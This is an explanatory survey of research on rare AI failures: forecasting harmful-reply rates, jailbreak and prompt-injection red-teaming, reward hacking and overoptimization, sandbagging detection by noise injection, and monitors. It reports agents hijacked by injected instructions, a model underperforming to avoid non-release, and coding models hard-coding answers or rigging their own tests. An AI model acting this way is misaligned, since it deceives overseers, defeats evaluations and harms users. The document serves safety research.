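A fuzzed program usually does the same thing every time it receives the same file. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, normally picks each word of its reply at random from a range of likely ones, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Random testing can therefore mean sending the same request many times as well as sending many different ones.

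Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while users send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from small tests how bad the worst requests would be after release.

### The elicitation probability

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a randomly drawn reply to it contains a particular behaviour, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. A single reply shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, but the elicitation probability distinguishes a query that produces the behaviour once in a hundred attempts from one that produces it once in a billion, even if the model refused both when tested.

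Jones and colleagues use it to define three kinds of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, although no single query is dangerous by itself.

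### Forecasting the worst query

To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the highest scores lie close to a line:

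log(1/n) = aψₙ + b,

where ψₙ is the score that only 1 in n queries reaches. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, solve for ψₙ at a larger n, and convert the result back with p = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

This means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, it will be 2.67 for 1 in 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 1 in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore produce no harmful replies and still let testers predict that 1 in 100,000 queries will fail about once in 60 attempts.

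Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each topic, then used small random subsets to represent testing and larger ones to represent deployment. They mainly tested versions of Claude from 2024. The log-normal method, included for comparison, fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and extrapolates from it. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

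| Forecast | Test queries | Deployment queries | Error, Gumbel | Error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 100–1,000 | Up to 100,000 | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, though 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. The log-normal method underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Typical queries were therefore a poor guide to the worst ones, and the ten riskiest test queries were a better one.

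Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because that takes much less compute than sampling replies. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and looked for the keyword anywhere in the reply. The average error fell to 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. But a few hundred replies cannot measure probabilities far below 1%, which limited how large the errors in this experiment could be.

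They also tested ordinary use, in which no one is trying to cause harm. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as ones that make the model a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, for example resisting a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability the model would give that answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Forecasts matter most when no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer the likelier one, and in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively.

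The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, far less than the step from a small test to billions of requests. The test and deployment queries also came from the same distribution. A failure whose trigger is absent from the test, like Hilton's example of a model that misbehaves in 2032, would not show up in the ten highest scores.

### Estimating a rare failure with a less safe model

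The forecast needs elicitation probabilities, and measuring them takes many samples when harmful replies are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured them directly. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small models, without any trick to get round the models' safety training, and sampled 10,000 replies to each request. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful reply.

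| Model | One reply, most likely words | At least one of 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which replies were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the number of replies grows. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests even if the model under test were perfectly safe. So the true figures may be lower.

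To avoid sampling so many replies, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity so that it refuses less often. They sample replies from that version, then correct for the difference by importance sampling, as Uesato and colleagues did with dangerous starting conditions. For a request c, the estimate from k replies is

Q̂(c) = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ|c)/q(xᵢ|c)] · h(xᵢ),

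where p(xᵢ|c) and q(xᵢ|c) are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give reply xᵢ, and h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise.

The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 replies, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 replies from the original model would contain no harmful reply about 95% of the time. It also worked for flattering the user and inventing facts, two failures that arise from harmless questions. For these failures, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the failure was rare.

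A small sample will probably miss any type of harmful reply that the unsafe version almost never gives. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two versions and choosing the mixture that best covers the harmful replies seen in a trial. Directly sampling 10,000 replies cannot check the smallest estimates, some of which are far below one in a million. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed model.

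From the estimates for single requests, Angell and colleagues predict the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds a risk threshold τ:

1 − P(Q ≤ τ)ⁿ,

where P(Q ≤ τ) is the share of requests in the test at or below the threshold. The predictions were close to the results on unseen requests. But the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and both came from a random split of 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests. Most unseen requests therefore probably had close relatives in the test, which makes this a much easier task than the forecasts by Jones and colleagues.

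### When forecasts and searches mislead

A developer could instead optimize for a rare failure, by searching for prompts that cause it or by training the model to produce it. Jones and colleagues point out that this can find failures too rare to ever occur in use. It can also miss failures, because the search covers the wrong kind of input or stops at a prompt that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

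A search therefore overstates the risk from ordinary use if it finds a long string of meaningless characters that no user would type. Attackers could still copy the string once someone publishes it, just as Go players copied the cyclic attack. A search understates the risk if, for instance, it rewords requests to a chatbot when the real danger is an instruction hidden in a web page that the model reads.

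Forecasts from random samples are likely to be too low when attackers adapt their queries to the model or when users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues tested neither case. Forecasts can also be too high, as they tended to be when Jones and colleagues used them to decide which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. The overestimates tended to grow as the forecasts extrapolated further. Choosing by forecast still identified the better model in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true risks differed by a factor of more than 100, it was right 79% of the time.

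### Random variations and optimized prompts

The closest equivalent to fuzzing is to vary a prompt at random. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tested up to 10,000 random variations of each harmful request, each generated independently of earlier results. The share of requests that had produced a harmful reply rose roughly as a power law with the number of variations, so the success rate at large numbers of variations could be predicted from smaller numbers.

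Ordinary rewording can have a large effect too. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 paraphrases of each harmful request, without instructing it to make them more effective. Some paraphrases changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. A few dozen paraphrases can evidently come close to a language model's weaknesses, whereas random noise rarely found those of image classifiers.

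Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, compared random sampling with optimization more directly. They ran five optimization methods against four small models and sampled many replies at each step, whereas earlier tests usually judged a single reply at the end. Sampling more replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation. Only one method, and to a lesser extent a second, consistently improved on its starting prompt. Some of the success that researchers credited to optimization may therefore have come from drawing a new reply at every step.

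Where optimization worked, it mainly made the model refuse less often. The replies that were not refusals became hardly more harmful as the search went on. In this experiment, optimized and random failures differed in how often they occurred and in the prompts that caused them, but much less in what the model wrote. A monitor that checks replies would have a better chance of catching both than one that checks for suspicious prompts, although Beyer and colleagues did not test monitors.

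Random sampling didn't match the best search, however. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 50 replies to each optimized prompt produced harmful answers for 84% of requests. With the original prompts, 50 replies produced them for 46% of requests, and 1,000 replies for 65%. The comparison somewhat favors the search, which used more computation. It took 250 steps, and by the paper's estimate for this type of search, each step takes as much computation as 92 replies, so the whole search used as much as about 23,000 replies.

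A single reply may not show which of two models is safer. When Beyer and colleagues drew one reply per request, Gemma 3 1B seemed more resistant to one attack than Llama 3.1 8B, but it seemed less resistant when they drew 50. Angell and colleagues found a similar reversal between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after 1,000 replies.

### What automated red-teamers found

Early automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that failed, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. Laboratories have since trained attackers with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many attacks and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

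Much of this work concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an AI agent reads while working for a user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained against the agent in OpenAI's web browser. The attacker could test candidate attacks in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning about them before choosing one. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports, and could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office message and the agent sent the user's resignation instead. Such failures might be much harder for outsiders to find, because they cannot see the agent's full reasoning.

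OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) trained a later attacker by self-play against a group of defending models. The attacker was rewarded for causing failures, and the defenders for resisting and finishing their original task. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios that differed from those in its training, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. An early version discovered a new class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

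*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report by 智东西, says Anthropic got similar results with Anvil, an automated red-teaming system built on Claude. In biosafety tests, the failures Anvil found were more severe than those found by human testers in 23 of 24 combinations and equally severe in the other. In another test, Anvil needed 435 requests to find the first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts had needed about 102,200. These results show that Anvil needs fewer requests and finds worse failures than humans do, but they don't show that the failures are of a new kind.

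Comparisons between people and machines are hard to interpret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that human contestants range from beginners to experts, so an average can understate what people can do. It also notes that a person needs far more resources per attempt than a program does. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges and found that automated attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and those users may already have been more skilled.

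None of these reports compares the trained attackers with random variation on an equal budget, so they don't establish that random testing would have missed the new attacks. The nearest comparison is with untrained attackers. GPT-Red stole data from a coding agent in more of the ten test scenarios than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had only instructed to attack. *David vs. Goliath* (Kachman, 2026) reports a bigger difference for an attacker that persuades another model to misuse its tools. On very hard tasks, training raised the attacker's success rate from 1.7% to 67.0%. On the tasks it solved, the expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3.

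### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Kachman's attacker also tended to converge on one short, simple attack pattern, which nevertheless worked on several other families of models. When a search is rewarded only for success, it gets no extra reward for finding a second weakness once it has found one that works. *AutoPI* (2026) observes that most earlier prompt-injection attackers optimized for success and efficiency but not for diversity.

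*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by a team from KTH in Stockholm, Zhejiang University and the University of Waterloo. The team ran two trained attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks. They then retrained the model on each attacker's successes and tested it with three unfamiliar attacks. The last row of the table gives the result for the most effective of the three.

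| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after retraining | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence. The difference was only 19 tasks against 11, out of 40 that the researchers chose because they were easy to break, but the pattern held in three of their four set-ups. The researchers attributed it at least partly to repetition. Both attackers' variety checks measured wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

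How varied a set of failures looks depends on the measure. *AutoPI* lists several measures from earlier work, including the distance between two attacks in wording or in numerical summaries of their meaning, and the number of cells filled in a grid of risks and attack styles. *AutoRed* (2025) compared attack methods by meaning and found that those based on templates or fixed patterns of alteration produced less varied prompts, with different wording but similar content. Google's red-teaming system for Gemini 4 rewards novel techniques, but according to *AutoPI*, Google has not published how many techniques the system covers.

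*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) gives indirect evidence on whether attacks devised by people and attacks devised by a machine succeed on the same requests. Its system succeeded on 75% of test cases with only the human attacks, 78% with only the machine's and 82% with both, although the text gives the last figure as 86%. If the two sets had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked in about 94% of cases. The lower combined rate suggests that they mostly succeeded on the same cases, but the system may not have tried every attack on every case.

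### Fixed and adaptive tests

A defence that stops a known set of attacks may recognize only those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that defences that had done well against fixed sets of attacks did badly against attacks adapted to those defences.

PIPETTE, the researchers' own defence in Zorz's report, showed a milder version of this. It gives the attacker an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new technique, then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, but these tasks were known weak spots, so part of the increase may come from the choice of tasks.

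OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. KataGo had a similarly low loss rate against a known attacker, but that did little to predict its performance against the next one. A harder test for GPT-5.6 Sol would be a new attacker trained against the finished model. OpenAI reports that robustness has improved with each release, but that it kept finding new attacks on existing models as it scaled up the attacker's training.

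## Agents trained on a flawed reward

Developers reward an automated red-teamer for making another system fail. They can also cause failures unintentionally, by training an agent on a proxy reward with a flaw that it learns to exploit. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied such failures in four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards and scored the agents on the true reward.

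| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards high average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
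| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues increased optimization pressure mainly by using larger networks. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of those cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, so results from smaller networks would have given little warning.

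Other kinds of optimization pressure had similar effects. With a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not caused a drop. In traffic, giving the agent finer control of acceleration reduced the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same.

### Stopping the cars on the ramp

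In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The agent controls some of the cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that highway traffic never slowed down. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

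Suppose nine cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has 3 kilometres to go. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 15 metres per second and arrive in 200 seconds. If it waits for an hour, the other nine travel at 20 metres per second and arrive in 150 seconds. While the nine are driving, the average speed of all ten cars is 18 metres per second instead of 15. But the average commute is at least 495 seconds instead of 200.

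Random noise in the controls could also leave a car stuck on the ramp for a moment, but would rarely keep it there for a whole run. The larger networks stopped the cars because that earned more reward, so making the policy more tolerant of noise would not help.

Some of the other failures are more debatable. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward also penalizes the political damage from acting before the public sees signs of an outbreak. Larger networks also reduced the diabetic patient's health risk, but the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Whether these policies are bad depends on how much weight the designers give to political damage and expense.

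A flawed proxy can also be harmless. In the version of Riverraid that penalizes shooting, the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but flew better and survived longer, which earned them points at checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

### Agreement before optimization

Agents can learn to hack a proxy reward even when it correlates highly with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each policy, using a version from the first 1% of training and the version with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually positive and substantial in the early version. It was lower in the trained version but still high, even where the agent had learned to hack.

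The exception was the task with the stopped cars, where the correlation was negative, so checking the early policy could have warned the designers. The correlation was somewhat informative, since hacking was worst where the correlation was negative and absent in the pairs with the highest correlations. But a positive correlation did not rule out hacking.

Random testing of an early policy cannot reveal how the proxy reward relates to the goal under a strategy the policy never uses, but further training can make that strategy its usual one.

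### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Researchers often measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the original policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where y runs over all possible outputs. It is zero if the policies are identical and grows as π favours outputs that were rare under π₀. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that doubles the probability of half its outputs and never produces the rest has moved log 2, or 0.69 nats.

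For best-of-n selection, the distance has a simple formula. Rank all outputs by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, in such a way that the original policy is equally likely to produce any rank. The best of n outputs has rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n can be the winner and the other n − 1 must rank below it. The KL divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹), which equals log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. For the winner, the average of log u is −1/n, so

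KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.4 nats for the best of 10, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. As long as there are no ties, the formula does not depend on what the score measures, so a score that ranked outputs in a fixed but meaningless order would move the policy just as far.

### The true reward rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how the true reward changes as this distance grows. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used the scores of a language model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller models on this model's preferences between pairs of answers, then used the smaller models as proxy rewards.

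The true reward first rose and then fell. With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the results, one for best-of-n selection and one for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gain and β how strongly over-optimization reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the true reward peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which means choosing the best of about 150 outputs. The whole gain disappears at d = 4, or 16 nats, which requires about 24 million outputs. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

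If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. The researchers therefore attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimization produces outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxy models had smaller values of β. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their true reward peaked at almost the same distance as that of smaller policies.

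These curves date from 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains why the square root appears. It proves that if the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy K nats from the original can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For the best of 1,000 answers, the limit is 3.4σ, close to the 3.2σ that a perfect judge would achieve on average.

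The amount of data sets a second limit on the gain. If the proxy learned from M comparisons, it has information about at most 2M answers, of which only a share p may be relevant to a given prompt. The gain therefore cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). If every answer is relevant, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. Optimizing well beyond log(pM) nats cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

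Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they found the highest true reward they could reach by selecting from up to 8,192 answers. This maximum grew roughly as √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The judge was again a model, so neither experiment measures errors in how people express what they want.

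### When rare errors are enormous

A common safeguard is to penalize KL divergence during training so that the policy stays close to the original. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty's effect depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error size grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

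Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², which is a heavy tail. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least about 10 points of proxy reward on average, at a distance of 0.08 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs can gain as much, at a distance of 0.00015 nats. With a light tail of e⁻ᵗ, the same two changes would each require a distance of about 10 nats.

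If the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original policy and being no more useful. The KL penalty barely increases, and random tests of the trained policy could easily miss the change.

If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit. Similar results hold for selecting outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. When the score is the sum of the error and the true value, an extremely high score is nearly always due to the error if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, whereas both are likely to contribute if neither is heavy-tailed.

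Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. The best result was a very inefficient hack, because using it 1% of the time would have moved the policy 13 nats for an average gain of about 0.02 points.

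This makes the catastrophic case less likely for those models, but light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. The reassuring results also require errors to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that errors in practice probably are not. They show that catastrophic policies exist, but not that training would find them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true reward declined without an obviously heavy tail, so a light tail does not guarantee that the true reward keeps rising.

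### Random changes to the policy

Training moves a policy towards a higher score, whereas adding random noise to its weights moves it in no particular direction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that some changes increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or the true reward, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random and targeted changes of equal size in three language models of about 7 to 8 billion weights. They tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests. Random changes had almost no effect until they reached a certain size, beyond which the models lost all these abilities. They found with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions did not impair Qwen2.5-7B's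 refusals at a standard deviation of 0.01. When they used optimization to find the most damaging direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

Training on harmful examples caused a more selective failure than random noise did. After only ten steps, Qwen2.5-7B began its replies with "Sure, here is" and largely stopped refusing, but it kept its other abilities. When noise was added to Qwen and Llama, refusals and general knowledge broke down at about the same noise level, so a model noisy enough to stop refusing would also have been too damaged to give much help. In the third model, Mistral, refusals broke down at a lower noise level than general knowledge.

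Chen and colleagues also prove that tolerance of random noise limits the damage from any training. If a model with noise of standard deviation σ scores p on a test, then after training has moved its weights by a distance L, the noisy model still scores at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ).

The geometry is the same as for noisy images and has the same weakness. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to 50% once L reaches about 0.004, while the noise moves a network of 7 billion weights by about 250. The guarantee therefore covers only training that moves the weights a tiny fraction of the distance the noise does.

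Random changes can weaken a model's refusals, as harmful training also does. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found that adding noise to either the weights or the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct made attacks on its safety training succeed more often. Larger doses of activity noise had a greater effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which random shifts in activity also weakened refusals.

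Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, measured the average change in its internal activity, and added that change to the original model. The model then gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested, most of them unrelated to code. When they added the change at high strengths, the output degenerated and coherent harmful answers became less frequent. Weakened refusals are a poor sign of what caused a failure, because random noise and training can both produce them. A harmful answer that is competent and on topic is better evidence of training, though not proof.

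Random noise sometimes removes a trained failure. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They instructed some models to answer wrongly and used others trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Another model, Mistral Large, underperformed without being told to after reading a note that high scores would prevent its release. They then added increasing amounts of noise to the weights, with five random draws at each level, and compared the best score with the score without noise.

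For ordinary models, the best score with noise was at most 14% higher than the original, a gain small enough that it could come from picking the best of many tries. For sandbagging models, the best score was between 1.2 and 10 times the original. Noise raised one password-locked model's score on a mathematics test fivefold, and it could also restore Mistral Large's full performance. Noise apparently disrupts the mechanism for underperforming on purpose more easily than the one for solving the problems. Tice and colleagues did not test hacks learned from a flawed reward, so it is unclear whether noise would disrupt those too.

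When someone selects among randomly altered models, the selected changes are no longer purely random. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of randomly altered copies of a language model, kept those that did best on a task, and had them vote on the answers. With 50 copies voting, this method mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning that used the same amount of training computation. Individual copies tended to improve at some tasks and get worse at others.

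Altering the weights may not be essential. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and added a random bias to the scores from which it picks its next word. On most reasoning tasks, this worked as well as altering the weights, or better. They attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting. If so, selecting among random variations is a form of optimization, and a flawed selection score could favour hacks just as a flawed training reward does.

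The optimization method may still affect how often a model exploits a flawed reward. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained language models by repeatedly adding random noise to the weights and moving towards the versions that scored well. They report that this method was less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning.

### Forecasting when hacking takes over

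Pan and colleagues studied small agents, some with networks of only a handful of units. Reward hacking is now a practical problem in training language models to write code, where a model can earn full reward by tampering with the tests. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict before training when such a hack would become dominant. They define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

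The data come from 325 training runs on programming problems, using two sizes of the Qwen3 model. One set of problems let the model write its own test function, which it could make trivial to pass. Another showed the model a few example tests, so it could hard-code the expected answers instead of solving the problem.

The share of hacks before training did not determine when hacking took hold. Suppose one hack begins in 1% of attempts and its odds grow by 3% per step, while another begins in 0.01% and its odds grow by 10% per step. The first takes about 155 steps to reach half of all attempts, and the second takes about 97. Ranking the two hacks by how often they appear in random samples from the original model would put the slower one first.

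The simulator SimHack estimates these dynamics without running the full training. For each programming problem, it stores the chances that the model solves it, hacks it or does something else. It draws simulated attempts from those chances, then adjusts the chances for all problems according to what was rewarded. It fits the size of the adjustments to a few real runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and tested it on eight unseen training methods for the larger one. It predicted the median onset with an error of 11.3%, and its ranking of the eight methods had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking. Five real runs of each method gave worse estimates, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Runs of a weaker system helped to predict the failures of a stronger one, as they did for the driving and humanoid agents of Uesato and colleagues.

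Deng and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose the order of the training problems. The orders they selected with SimHack delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many alternatives. Giving the model more attempts per problem also led to earlier hacking, possibly because it had more chances to discover a rare hack.

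Among the original model's attempts that passed only the visible example tests, honest but incorrect programs were relatively common and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated as training continued. A tester who sampled the original model could have seen both failures and still concentrated on the honest errors, which training did not amplify.

SimHack needs earlier runs in the same environment and a detector that recognizes the hack. It can predict when a known loophole will take over, but not whether a model will discover an unknown one.

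### Distance from a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues also asked whether a monitor could detect reward hacking without seeing the true reward. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, gives the monitor one trusted policy, usually a fairly small network with acceptable behaviour, and a set of other policies to judge. One of the researchers labelled these other policies acceptable or problematic based on their true reward, and left out ambiguous cases.

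The detectors run an unknown policy and regularly compare its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same situation. Two of them average the differences over the run, one using Jensen–Shannon distance and the other Hellinger distance. The third uses the range of the Hellinger distances. The table gives the AUROC of each detector.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
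|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only nearby | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed instead of commute | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The results ranged from worse than guessing to fairly good, and each detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The samples were small, so small differences between detectors are unreliable. The COVID task had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, so 45.2% means the detector ranked 19 of 42 pairs correctly.

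A policy can be unusual without being bad. Larger networks in Riverraid acted differently from smaller ones partly because they flew better. Improvements and reward hacks both increase the distance from the trusted policy, so a distance measure cannot be used to distinguish them. The random opponents in Gleave and colleagues' simulated contests were also unusual but mostly harmless.

A bad policy can look fairly ordinary if the harm comes from only a few decisions, such as imposing restrictions somewhat early. Averaging over the whole run dilutes those decisions, which may be why the range did so much better than the averages on the COVID task. The detectors used only actions as input, whereas monitors for language models can use a transcript or the network's internal activity.

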